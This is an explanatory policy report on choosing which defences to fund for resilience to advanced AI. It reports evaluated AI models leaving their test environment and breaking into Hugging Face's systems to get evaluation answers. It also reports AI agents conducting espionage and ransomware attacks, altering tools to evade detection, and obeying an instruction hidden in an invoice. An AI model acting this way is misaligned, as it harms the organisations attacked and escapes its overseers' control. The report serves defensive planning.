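# Criteria for choosing which historical defences to invest in for resilience to advanced AI

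## The four defences and the need to choose between them

Resilience to advanced AI is a society's capacity to limit, and recover from, the harm that AI capabilities cause once they have spread. It complements controls on the capabilities themselves, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or releasing it only to selected users. Resilience depends on arrangements outside the model, such as how a bank checks a caller's identity, who pays when a hospital's records leak, and how many people a water company employs to watch its network.

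Four defences helped societies contain dangerous technologies before AI: authentication, liability, insurance and defensive staffing (employing professional defenders). Money, legislative time and skilled people are limited, so a funder or government that wants more resilience has to decide which defences to strengthen first.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) gives three reasons for not relying on model controls alone. First, training gets cheaper, so more and more developers can build any given capability, and supervising all of them becomes impractical. The computing for GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Second, small teams with access to a model's trained parameters can cheaply remove its safeguards. Third, controls limit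 legitimate uses as well as harmful ones. A model with no virology knowledge is less useful to both bioterrorists and medical students. The paper compares this to climate policy, where cutting emissions and adapting to a warmer climate are separate jobs and governments need to do both.

Writers in this field define resilience in different ways. Bernardi and colleagues define it as the capacity to adapt, through a repeated cycle of identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring the results. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that over 30 countries helped to guide, defines it as the ability of societal systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) borrows an older definition from social science, the ability of communities to cope with outside stress,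 and notes a tension in it, since coping preserves the existing order while adapting may mean changing it. The same tension arises in choosing defences, because hiring more security staff helps present institutions carry on unchanged, while a new liability rule changes what those institutions owe to other people.

### Two ways of sorting defences

Bernardi and colleagues start from a causal chain with five links: someone develops a capability, it diffuses to users, someone uses it in a potentially harmful way, an initial harm follows, and that harm leads to a wider impact. Controls on models act on the first two links. Adaptation acts on the other three by avoiding the harmful use, defending against the initial harm, and remedying the damage.

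Their running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal tailors deceptive emails to particular people. A company can avoid the attack by making its employees' names and contact details hard to find. It can defend itself by training staff to recognise such emails, or by giving very few employees access to sensitive files. As a remedy, they suggest planting false documents on the company's servers, so that buyers of the stolen information cannot rely on it.

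Avoidance can work by making a harmful act harder to carry out, which military strategists call deterrence by denial, or by threatening a penalty for it, which they call deterrence by punishment. Although a penalty comes after the harm, Bernardi and colleagues class it as avoidance because its main effect is to discourage others from doing the same.

Bengio and colleagues instead sort defences by function. Resistance measures reduce the likelihood or severity of a shock before it happens, absorption measures keep critical services running during it, recovery measures restore normal service afterwards, and adaptation measures change the system so that it is less vulnerable next time. Their table of examples, drawn from risks that did not involve AI, lists multi-factor authentication (a login that needs two different kinds of proof, such as a password and a phone) under resistance to cyberattacks.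 It lists legal liability under adaptation in the row on synthetic media, and insurance under adaptation in a row of measures that apply to many risks.

Neither scheme has an entry for security staff, though both list the tasks they do. The table below places the four defences in both schemes, following each scheme's own examples where they exist and otherwise applying its logic.

| Defence | Place in the scheme of Bernardi and colleagues | Place in the scheme of Bengio and colleagues |
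|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Avoid (proof of humanity for new social-media accounts); defend (records of where a photograph came from) | Resist (multi-factor authentication) |
| Liability | Avoid (a credible threat of having to pay); remedy (compensation) | Adapt (liability for undisclosed synthetic content) |
| Insurance | Remedy (victims recover lost money) | Adapt (long-term investment in safety) |
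| Defensive staffing | Defend (finding and patching software flaws); remedy (restarting a power grid) | Resist (vulnerability assessments); recover (restoring systems from backups) |

Insurance is hard to assign to a single defence. Bernardi's plain-language companion piece, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, treats it as remedy, since a payout reaches the victim after the theft. Bengio and colleagues treat it as adaptation, since the terms of a policy can push firms to invest in safety. Both classifications are right, because they refer to different parts of the insurance contract.

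The schemes are good for finding gaps. A government that has spent everything on prevention can see with either one that it has nothing in place for recovery. But they were not designed to rank defences, and Bernardi and colleagues expressly make no claim about the merits of the measures they list. A treasury cannot choose between funding multi-factor authentication and insurance just by knowing that the first is a form of resistance and the second a form of adaptation.

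### What each defence is

Authentication means checking that a person, message, device or software agent is what it claims to be. Its most familiar forms are passwords, biometric checks and single sign-on systems, which governed digital life for three decades, according to *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026).

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. The law may place it on the person who caused the harm or on a firm that could have prevented it. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) applies the precedent of nuclear power to AI. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators must hold financial cover against claims from the public.

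Insurance is a contract that moves the cost of a possible loss to an insurer, who may set safety conditions in return. Steam boilers are the classic example. HSB, founded in 1866 as the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, says that American boilers were exploding almost once every four days in the 1850s, and that its founders' idea was to sell insurance and inspections together. A British company had already done so in 1859, according to *Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* reports that Hartford's inspectors examined 332 boilers in one February and found 226 defects, 26 of them dangerous.

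Defensive staffing means employing people, with their tools, to detect and stop attacks and repair the damage. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan describe how the internet brought worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) and billions of dollars in damage. Software makers and security professionals responded with automated testing, better patching, and bounties for anyone who reported a flaw, and governments did not restrict access to computers.

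Each of these names covers several kinds of investment, and authentication is the clearest example. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Glossary* of digital identity defines authentication of a person as a process in which the person proves control of something, such as a password or a security key, that is bound to an account. Authenticity of a message is the property that data came from its purported source. A message authentication code, a checksum that sender and receiver compute with a shared secret key, reveals tampering but cannot prove to an outsider which of them wrote the message, because both hold the key. A digital signature is made with a key that only the signer holds, so it can support that proof, and a buyer who wants evidence for a court needs one.

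Software agents, AI systems that carry out many steps towards a goal with little or no human direction, need something else again. Otsuka and colleagues separate four kinds of identity that people tend to run together:

- the model, meaning the trained parameters, of which there may be any number of copies
- the agent, meaning one configuration of that model, with its instructions and tools
- the workload, meaning the particular process now running on a particular machine
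- the delegation, meaning the authority that a person or organisation has passed to it

A certificate for the running process shows that the other party is a trusted program, but not what the program will do next. Delegation is also difficult because agents often log in as the user, so an outside service cannot tell the two apart. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes an access token that names both the user and the agent.

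These investments are also at different stages. Multi-factor login for employees is an established product. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues were still asking the public what strong authentication for an AI agent would consist of, in the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). They left agents from untrusted outside sources out of the project's first phase. By November, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) described an increasingly capable set of products for identifying agents. A grant "for authentication" might therefore fund a mature product for a hospital's staff or a research programme on agents, and the two are unlikely to deserve the same priority.

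The other three defences divide in similar ways. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, distinguish two kinds of insurance, first-party cover, which pays for damage to the policyholder's own systems, and liability cover, which pays when someone else sues the policyholder. Liability cover depends on liability law, because a firm that owes nothing has no liability to insure. Liability itself can fall on the user of an AI system, the business that deployed it or the developer, and each option is a separate legislative proposal. Defensive staffing can mean a night shift that monitors a bank's network or a repair team that several small hospitals share.

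### Why past success does not settle the choice

The defence with the best historical record may not be the best investment for resilience to advanced AI. Boiler inspection has a good record, but an inspector in the 1860s dealt with an object that stayed in one place, changed little between visits and could fail in only a few ways. Three features of advanced AI weaken the analogy with boilers.

The attacker may now be software. The German Marshall Fund's *When Robots Go Phishing* relays the AI company Anthropic's report of what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack to run without substantial human intervention. Passwords, fines and lawsuits developed around people, who tire, have bodies and can lose their savings. Defenders also use AI agents, which cause accidents of their own. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that some damaging incidents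 are inevitable when agents behave unpredictably, and at speed, inside tightly connected systems.

AI capabilities change within months. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, which means it grows about eightfold between one annual insurance renewal and the next. Several of them, including Trout, work for a company that insures AI and have a commercial interest in concluding that insurers need new methods, but the arithmetic does not depend on that interest. Societies adapted to earlier harms much more slowly. Complaints about car safety peaked in 1965, and road deaths began to fall around 1970, decades after cars had become common. Societies also took decades to act on the harm of smoking after it was widely understood.

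A boiler insurer had to understand only boilers, but a general-purpose AI model is competent in many fields. The same model may help one user find software flaws, another write fraudulent letters and a third do laboratory work, so a defence that blocks one kind of attack may leave the attacker with several others. This breadth also affects legitimate users. Trout and colleagues cite a count in which three providers account for over 80 per cent of deployments, and a defect at one of them could cause correlated losses, which hit many victims together because they share a cause.

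Kapoor and Narayanan would disagree with part of this. They point out that automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years, and that anyone could download them. Defenders adopted these tools, helped by their better access to the systems being tested, and software became safer. This is good evidence that a defence can survive a jump in attackers' abilities, but it comes from a single field. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that the transition was rough, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They say open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter, are only months behind the best closed ones. We can use history to find candidate defences and show that they can work, but not to show that they will work soon enough.

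### What a test has to do

From here on, a "test" means a question to ask about a defence before investing in it, whose answer can raise or lower its priority. A useful test must distinguish between the defences. "Would this help society to cope with AI?" fails because the answer is yes for all four. "Does it work without knowing who attacked?" is better because the answers differ. A login check can turn away a stranger without identifying them, whereas a claim for damages needs a defendant.

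Funders also need to be able to apply each criterion before they spend the money. They can establish now how long a defence took to spread in the past, or whether it needs a person at each step. They cannot know how many attacks it will have stopped by 2030, much as they would like to, and the sparse evidence on resilience measures against AI makes that number even harder to estimate.

A test must also do more than restate how bad the risk is. If a risk carries an expected loss *L*, and a defence removes a fraction *f* of that loss at cost *c*, each pound spent saves *fL*/*c*. Suppose the expected loss is £100 million. Defence A removes 20 per cent of it for £5 million, saving £4 per pound, while defence B removes 10 per cent for £1 million, saving £10 per pound. If the risk turns out to be twice as bad, the figures become £8 and £20, and B still saves more per pound. *L* is a common factor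 for defences against the same risk, so a higher estimate of it does not by itself favour one over another. It still affects how much to spend in total, and it matters to the comparison when the defences address different risks.

Ranking risks and ranking defences are thus separate tasks, and published work has done more of the first. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) prioritises risks that current or near-term systems make possible, that could cause serious harm, and that it can feasibly track and mitigate. These criteria are sensible for choosing a research topic, but an agency could apply them, settle on cyberattacks, and still not know whether to subsidise insurance or hire engineers. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* uses proxy indicators of a society's capacities to measure how well prepared it is. Its extension to agents, *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*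 (2026), selects among mitigations, but it adopts the priorities of an existing expert profile instead of assessing each measure against a fixed set of questions. SEI (2026) offers a closer model from climate policy, because it separates what makes a climate risk systemic from the criteria for judging whether a particular adaptation measure helps.

Five tests meet these requirements:

- Robustness to autonomous agents: does the defence still work when software, acting without a person at each step, is the attacker or the party under protection?
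- Speed: can the defence reach the coverage at which it works, and then keep up to date, before the capability it guards against becomes widely available?
- Robustness to attacks across many domains: does it protect against many kinds of attack, including several at once, or only against one?
- Dependence on attribution: does it need someone to establish who or what carried out the attack, and to what standard of proof?
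- Cost: what does it take in money, skilled people, lost privacy and lost beneficial use, and how much of the harm does it merely move to a less protected target?

None of the frameworks described above uses this set of tests. The first test draws on work about the identity of software agents, and the second on insurers' difficulties with a fast-changing risk. The third comes from the distinction that Bengio and colleagues make between measures for one risk and measures for many. The fourth extends the military distinction between denial and punishment, since a threat of punishment does little to deter an attacker who expects to stay unknown. Most of the fifth comes from Bernardi and colleagues' advice to weigh cost-effectiveness and the effect on beneficial activity. No body of experts has endorsed or validated the combination.

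## Robustness to autonomous agents

A defence passes this test if it keeps its effect when autonomous agents do the work that human attackers used to do. Many defences depend on the attacker being a person, although nobody may have planned them that way. They can depend on it in three ways:

- Attackers' labour is scarce. A fraudster can telephone only so many victims a day, so a bank can cope with a small fraud team.
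- Attackers fear punishment. A burglar who expects prison may stay at home. An agent has no liberty or savings to lose, and the person who started it may be abroad or unaware of what it is doing.
- Defenders can tell people from machines. A website that asks visitors to pick out the traffic lights in a photograph assumes that software cannot do it.

A short formula shows where each of these matters. An attack is worth attempting when

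*pG* > *wh* + *m* + *qF*

where *p* is the chance of success, *G* is what success is worth to the attacker, *h* is the hours of human work at an hourly wage *w*, *m* is the cost of computing, *q* is the chance of capture and *F* is the cost of the punishment. Agents reduce *h*. They may also reduce *q*, or leave nobody within reach for *F* to fall on. A check that keeps software out lowers *p* for attackers who rely on software, until the software can pass the check.

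Suppose that a small firm's customer list is worth £2,000 to a thief and that one attempt in ten succeeds, so an attempt brings in £200 on average. If an attempt takes 20 hours of skilled work at £30 an hour, it costs £600 and isn't worth making. If agents cut the human work to two hours and use £50 of computing, the cost falls to £110, and the attack pays as long as the expected punishment costs the thief less than £90. The firm was safe before only because an attack cost more than it brought in, so it can become a target without changing anything it does.

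Agents are often faster than people and competent in more subjects, but speed and breadth are separate from this criterion. An agent that phones bank customers, speaks at an ordinary pace and knows only one fraud is neither fast nor versatile, but its owner can run 10,000 copies of it, and the threat of prison does not deter any of them. A defence that cannot cope with such an agent fails this criterion, even if the bank installed it early and faces few other kinds of attack.

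### Do agents defeat the older defences?

The case against the older defences runs as follows:

1. The defence worked because attacking took human effort.
2. Agents remove the need for most of that effort.
3. Nothing else now limits attackers to the same degree.
4. So the defence no longer works.

The conclusion does not follow without step 3, because cheap attacks may still fail against a strong lock or a defender who also has agents.

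Step 1 is true of some defences and false of others. It is true of most security teams, because employers sized them for the number of attacks that people could mount. It is also true of systems that were safe because they were unusual. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), AI makes obscure configurations easy to understand and exploit, so obscurity no longer protects them. Insurance depends on attackers' labour indirectly, because insurers estimate future claims from past ones, and scarce labour kept past claims low. Liability depends more on fear than on scarce labour. A long random cryptographic key depends on neither. Even a million agents guessing at once would not find the key, unless someone found a weakness in the mathematics and users were slow to replace the algorithm.

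The need for labour also limited attackers because they had to rely on other people's cooperation. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* points out that people in a group differ in knowledge, experience and personality, and that the resulting friction helps them notice problems and change course. A criminal scheme that needs ten people must find ten who are willing to take part and keep quiet, whereas one person with a set of agents does not have that difficulty.

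### How much of the work agents did in 2025 and 2026

Step 2 is an empirical claim, and the evidence for it has grown quickly. The campaign the German Marshall Fund cited is the best-documented early case. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company believes is sponsored by the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to attack roughly 30 organisations in September 2025. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and the attackers got into a handful of them.

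Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and gave approval at a few points, such as before the agents used a flaw to break in and before they took data out. In one sequence, the AI worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In another, the AI spent two to six hours extracting a database and the operator spent five to 20 minutes on review. On those figures, a person who only reviewed and approved work could run roughly 18 to 30 such operations at once. Anthropic's estimate that people supplied 10 to 20 per cent of the effort across the whole campaign implies a smaller gain of five to ten times. A tenfold gain would still be enough to make the small firm in the example above worth robbing.

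The agents reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check their results. Anthropic regarded these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

By the following summer, several kinds of attackers were working in this way. Anthropic's 2026 report covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A lone French-speaking activist went after 42 targets, including European political parties, news outlets and think tanks, and broke into at least 14. Another attacker targeted about 30 AI companies in about four days, repeating one approach with small changes. An affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for data theft and extortion, used one breached supplier to collect login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

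None of these operations needed a wholly new technique. People still did some of the work, mainly choosing targets, reviewing results and turning them into money, and several of the most serious breaches came from operations in which a person directed every step. Anthropic concludes that autonomy lowers an attacker's costs but leaves the possible gains largely unchanged, so some targets that were not worth attacking before now are. In the formula, *h* falls and *G* barely changes.

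Security firms have reported both more and less autonomous cases. *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says* (Constantin, 2026) relays the security firm Sysdig's account of an agent that ran a whole ransomware attack, in which the attacker encrypts a victim's data and demands payment for the key. Sysdig found no human directing it. The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration items but never saved the key, so the victim could not have recovered them by paying. Such a mistake hurts the criminal's business but does more harm to a victim without backups. *3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu, November 2026) describes ransomware attacks in which a person did some of the work at the keyboard and an agent did the rest, which is closer to most of Anthropic's cases.

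Almost all of this evidence comes from companies that sell AI or security products, a dependence that Bengio and colleagues had already noted in February 2026. These companies choose which cases to publish and tend to pick striking ones. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a more moderate picture from a larger sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of that period to 56 per cent in the second, although better detection may explain part of the rise. Most users wanted help with preparation, such as writing malicious programs. Only 54 of the 832, or 6.5 per cent, used AI to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network.

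Guru and colleagues also found that an attacker's technical skill was a weak predictor of risk. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign received the maximum risk score of 100, yet it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because it had built software that let the AI link those techniques on its own.

One experiment gives less support to the idea that AI replaces attackers' skill. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, ran a randomised trial for the research organisation RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges, half of them with AI tools. For complete attacks, the differences between the groups were mostly not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI.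 On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Half of the AI users also had requests refused by the models.

AISI, which commissioned that trial, got very different results when it tested models working alone. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* defines the length of a task as the time a human expert would need for it. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could complete with 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, beat that trend. Mythos Preview also completed both of AISI's simulated attacks, a 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts and an attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10.

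These results are compatible because Aguirre and colleagues measured how much a 2025 model helps a person, while AISI measured what a 2026 model can do by itself. Step 2 concerns the latter. However, AISI gave the models initial access to simulated networks that had no active defences. Its tests therefore show that agents can do the work of an attack, but not that they would succeed against a bank that was monitoring its network.

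Computing can also replace skill. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, and finds that performance rose by a similar amount each time the computing budget was multiplied by the same factor, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker can therefore spend more on *m* and less on *wh*, and some attackers do not pay for *m*. For example, the activist with 42 targets worked for a month using only access keys stolen from customers of AI services.

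### Defenders with agents of their own

The main objection to step 3 is that defenders can use the same technology, as Anthropic's investigators did when they relied heavily on Claude to analyse the data from the 2025 campaign. Kapoor and Narayanan's history of automated flaw-finding also shows that a tool useful to both sides can leave software safer. But an incident in July 2026 shows how the objection can fail in practice.

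Several models that OpenAI was evaluating, including an unreleased one without the usual safety filters, left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports OpenAI's explanation that Hugging Face had seemed a likely source of answers to the evaluation. Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI identified its own models as the source. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened.

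When Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the work because the records contained attack commands. The team had to use an open-weight model on its own machines. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models without the restrictive filters. Defenders who have agents may therefore still find during an attack that safety filters block their use. Arranging access beforehand costs little compared with most defences, and some AI companies now subsidise such tools.

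The incident also suggests a limit to deterrence by punishment. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. If so, no person decided to attack Hugging Face, and the threat of prison or damages could not have deterred the attack directly. It could only have made OpenAI more careful about its testing, and the strength of that threat would have depended on who is legally liable for an agent's acts.

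Agents help defenders more with removing flaws before release than with recognising malicious software in use. A software maker can search its own code with full access to it, and an attacker gains nothing from a flaw that the maker has already removed. Recognising malicious software is harder because the attacker can rehearse in private. One espionage group, which Anthropic connects to Russia, had agents check whether security products detected its tools and then alter the tools until the products no longer did. Anthropic concludes that, "at least in theory", capable attackers can now get round new detection methods faster than defenders can produce them. A funder who relies on the objection to step 3 should therefore prefer work that defenders can finish before the attack begins.

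### Authentication of people

The test gives different results for different kinds of authentication. Three common methods illustrate this.

| Method | What it depended on | Effect when agents attack |
|---|---|---|
| Security questions, such as a previous address | The labour of looking up each victim | Fails, since software can look up everyone |
| Voice or video checks | The difficulty of imitating a person, and the ability to tell people from machines | Weakens as imitation improves |
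| Cryptographic key bound to a device | The attacker not having the key | Holds at login, but not necessarily before or after it |

The answers to security questions are facts that other people can find out. The questions gave some protection because a thief had to research each victim separately, but the case of the French-speaking activist shows that this is no longer much of an obstacle. Working alone, the activist used AI to build a search engine for personal data, loaded it with tens of millions of records from earlier breaches, and combined them with newly stolen material so that anyone could look up supporters of a political movement by name. With a database like that, finding the answers for a thousand people takes little more effort than finding them for one.

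Voice and video checks depend on impersonation being difficult. A convincing impostor used to need talent and preparation, and could impersonate only one person at a time. Software that imitates a voice removes the need for talent, and an agent can then make the calls. Checks on new customers have the same weakness. One criminal operation in Anthropic's 2026 report used bots to open accounts at exchanges and marketplaces, pass the identity checks automatically, and store the verified accounts for later use. Better detection of fakes can help for a time, but it has to keep improving as the fakes do.

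With a device-bound key, a phone or security key holds a secret number that never leaves it, and the website holds a matching public number. At each login the website sends a new random message, the device signs it with the secret number, and the website uses the public number to check the signature. In passkeys, a common form of this design, the signature also covers the website's address, so a signature made for a fake site doesn't work on the real one. This protection doesn't depend on the attacker being slow, frightened or human, and using thousands of agents brings an attacker without the key no closer to logging in.

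Attackers respond by bypassing the login. After a user logs in, the website usually gives the browser a token so that the user need not log in again for each page, and anyone who copies the token can use the account. The ShinyHunters affiliate collected such tokens. Account recovery matters just as much, because if a bank issues excellent keys but replaces a lost one after a telephone call and two security questions, an attacker who can answer the questions can get into the account. Buying the keys therefore improves robustness to agents only if the buyer also closes weak recovery routes and either ties tokens to the device or makes them expire quickly.

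### Agents that hold valid credentials

A harder case is when the agent is authorised to log in. Suppose a small company gives an agent the key to its bank account to pay bills, and a thief sends an invoice with a hidden instruction to pay the money into a different account. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* notes that agents may fail to distinguish their user's request from text that comes from elsewhere. If this agent makes that mistake, it logs in from the company's own computer with the company's own key and pays the thief. The bank correctly authenticates its customer's agent, but this does not prevent the theft.

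An agent can also go wrong without a thief, by pursuing its task in a way its owner never intended, as OpenAI's agents did in July. A stronger login helps in neither case. The company needs authorisation, meaning rules about what an authenticated party may do. The bank might let the agent pay existing suppliers up to £500 a day, and ask a director to approve any payment to a new account. The hidden instruction would then produce a request for approval instead of a transfer. But if the director has to approve every payment, the agent saves little work, and someone who approves a hundred requests a day may soon stop reading them.

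Limits on agents work only if the bank can tell the agent from the director. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* proposes a token that names both, which would let the bank apply the agent's limits, record which of the two acted, and cancel the agent's access without locking the director out.

An agent identifier extends the idea to dealings between strangers. It is a label, preferably digitally signed, that links an agent to a record of who runs it, for whom, and with what permissions. Criminals will leave it off, so it protects a website only if the website gives less access to software without one. Identifiers would be more useful when legitimate agents go wrong. If OpenAI's agents had carried them, Hugging Face would have known whom to contact, although an agent that has left its test environment may no longer carry its identifier.

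Attackers can also steal agents' identifiers. Anthropic observes that when attackers use a stolen key to an AI service, their activity appears to be the key owner's. The same would happen with a stolen agent identifier unless it worked on only one machine or expired quickly.

The relevant standards are at an early stage. NIST has postponed work on outside agents, so its first results will help companies manage their own agents before they help banks judge agents run by strangers. That order makes sense for the bill-paying agent but does little about attackers.

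Personhood credentials verify that users are people instead of identifying software. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that someone is a real person who does not already hold a credential, then gives them one. The holder can then prove to a website that they are a person without revealing who they are, and the website can allow one account per credential. The cryptography prevents websites from combining their records to work out who the holder is.

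Personhood credentials limit how many false identities an attacker can create, but they don't show that a person is at the keyboard, because a holder can lend or sell the credential to someone who runs an agent. An attacker who wants 10,000 accounts on a forum needs 10,000 people's credentials, which would cost £200,000 at £20 each, whereas software alone might have opened the accounts for a few hundred pounds. The credentials are therefore most useful where harm depends on the number of false identities, as with online comments or free trial accounts. They are much less useful for protecting a bank account, where one successful impostor is enough.

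The issuer's own checks also have to resist agents. Anthropic describes a scheme in which victims on a fake website completed a genuine identity check and the attacker captured the verified session. A personhood credential issued through an ordinary online check would be vulnerable to the same attack. Enrolment in person would be safer, though it costs more and excludes people who cannot travel.

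### Defensive staffing

Security teams depend on attackers' labour being scarce more directly than any form of authentication does. Suppose a bank has 20 analysts, each of whom can clear 50 suspicious cases a day. The team can clear 1,000 cases a day and normally receives 800. Attackers then start using agents, and the number rises to 8,000 a day. After five days the backlog is 35,000 cases, which would take the team 35 days to clear even if no new ones arrived. To keep up, the bank would need 160 analysts.

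But if software correctly settles 95 per cent of the cases and passes the rest to analysts, only 400 a day remain, and eight analysts are enough. In general, the bank needs *N*(1 − *s*)/*k* analysts, where *N* is the number of cases that arrive each day, *s* is the share that software settles, and *k* is the number each analyst clears in a day.

| Cases a day | Share settled by software | Cases left for people | Analysts needed |
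|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0% | 800 | 16 |
| 8,000 | 0% | 8,000 | 160 |
| 8,000 | 95% | 400 | 8 |
| 80,000 | 95% | 4,000 | 80 |
| 80,000 | 98.75% | 1,000 | 20 |

The last two rows matter because an attacker with a larger computing budget can generate more than 8,000 cases. Each time the number of cases rises tenfold, the software must cut the share it leaves for people to a tenth if the team is to stay the same size. Hiring alone fails the test because the bank pays an annual salary for each additional analyst, while the attacker pays very little for each additional attempt. Hiring combined with good software may pass.

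The figure of eight analysts assumes that the software passes them exactly those cases it cannot settle correctly. Real software will also wrongly close some cases, which nobody then checks. Suppose 80 of the 8,000 daily cases are real attacks and the software closes 2 per cent of those attacks as harmless. The bank then misses 1.6 attacks a day, or 584 a year. If each costs £50,000, the annual loss is £29.2 million. Employing eight analysts instead of 160, at £60,000 each, saves about £9.1 million a year. On these invented figures, the software is worth using in place of people only if it misses no more than about 0.6 per cent of real attacks beyond those that people would have missed.

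Wrongly blocking harmless cases also costs money. If the software blocks 1 per cent of the 7,920 harmless cases, it locks out about 79 legitimate customers or employees every day. A bank might accept that, but a hospital may not accept locking a doctor out of a patient's records, so the same software could be a good investment for the bank and a bad one for the hospital.

The bank can also choose a number of analysts between eight and 160, such as its present 20. Eight would handle the difficult cases, and the other 12 could re-examine 600 of the 7,600 cases that the software closes each day, chosen at random. By checking about 8 per cent of these cases, they would find roughly one missed attack every eight days. This is too few to prevent much of the loss, but the bank could use the results to estimate how often its software fails. If attackers' agents discovered a kind of attack that the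 software did not recognise, and misses rose tenfold, the same 12 people would start finding more than one a day.

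## Speed of deployment and of updating

A defence may arrive after attackers have the capability it guards against, or it may arrive in time and then go out of date. These failures need separate tests, because a defence can pass one and fail the other. A bank may take years to give every customer a security key, but the keys then work for a long time without changes. The bank can start blocking a list of known fraudulent phone numbers within a day, but the fraudsters will have new numbers by the following week.

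### Warning time

Defenders usually get some warning, because a new capability tends to appear first in a model that only a few companies can afford to train. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how it then spreads. They write the performance *p* of a model as

*p* = *A*(*H*(*i*))

where *i* is the money spent on computing, *H* gives the number of operations that money buys, and *A* gives the performance that the algorithms get out of those operations. Hardware and algorithms both improve, so a company with a constant budget gets better models each year (the performance effect). The budget needed for any fixed level of performance also falls, which lets in more developers (the access effect).

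Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the number of operations a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the computing needed for one image-recognition task every nine months. Together, these rates halve the cost of a given result roughly every six and a half months. This closely matches the actual cost they report for training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy, which fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. At that pace, a model that costs £100 million to train would cost £1 million after about three and a half years, although language models may not follow the same trend.

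Most attackers will never train a model. They can wait for a developer to publish a capable model's trained parameters, or steal them. Either event immediately ends defenders' warning time, however expensive the model was to train.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time available to defenders an "adaptation buffer". She argues that a government can track the most advanced AI by watching the few largest computing clusters, because developing it always requires them. But the ability to help a novice attack a power grid is a fixed level of capability, which keeps getting cheaper to reach and stays just as dangerous after the frontier has moved on. Toner therefore expects controls to delay the spread of that ability but not to prevent it forever.

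Toner suggests that developers could lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases, and that researchers could lengthen it by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier, so that work on defences starts sooner. Her buffer begins with a clear forecast, which may come before the capability exists. For planning, it helps to divide this period into a head start, which is any time spent on the defence before the capability first appears in a restricted model, and warning time, which runs from that first appearance until the capability is widely available.

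Warning time helps only defenders who act on it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, got access to Claude Mythos Preview while Anthropic was restricting who could use it. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both the models and better techniques for directing them.

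Defenders may also get no warning. Toner worries that somebody might find a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Pilz and colleagues add that in some fields, such as biology, even a defender with a better model may be unable to stop an attacker with a slightly worse one.

### How far open-weight models trailed in late 2026

The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones is a practical measure of warning time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated this lag by testing hacking ability directly. *Open-weight models* collects estimates by the research group Epoch AI for both hacking and general ability. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted the days since a closed model first matched each open one on a general index. *How far behind are open models?*, a post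 on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 benchmarks, some with public questions and some with private ones.

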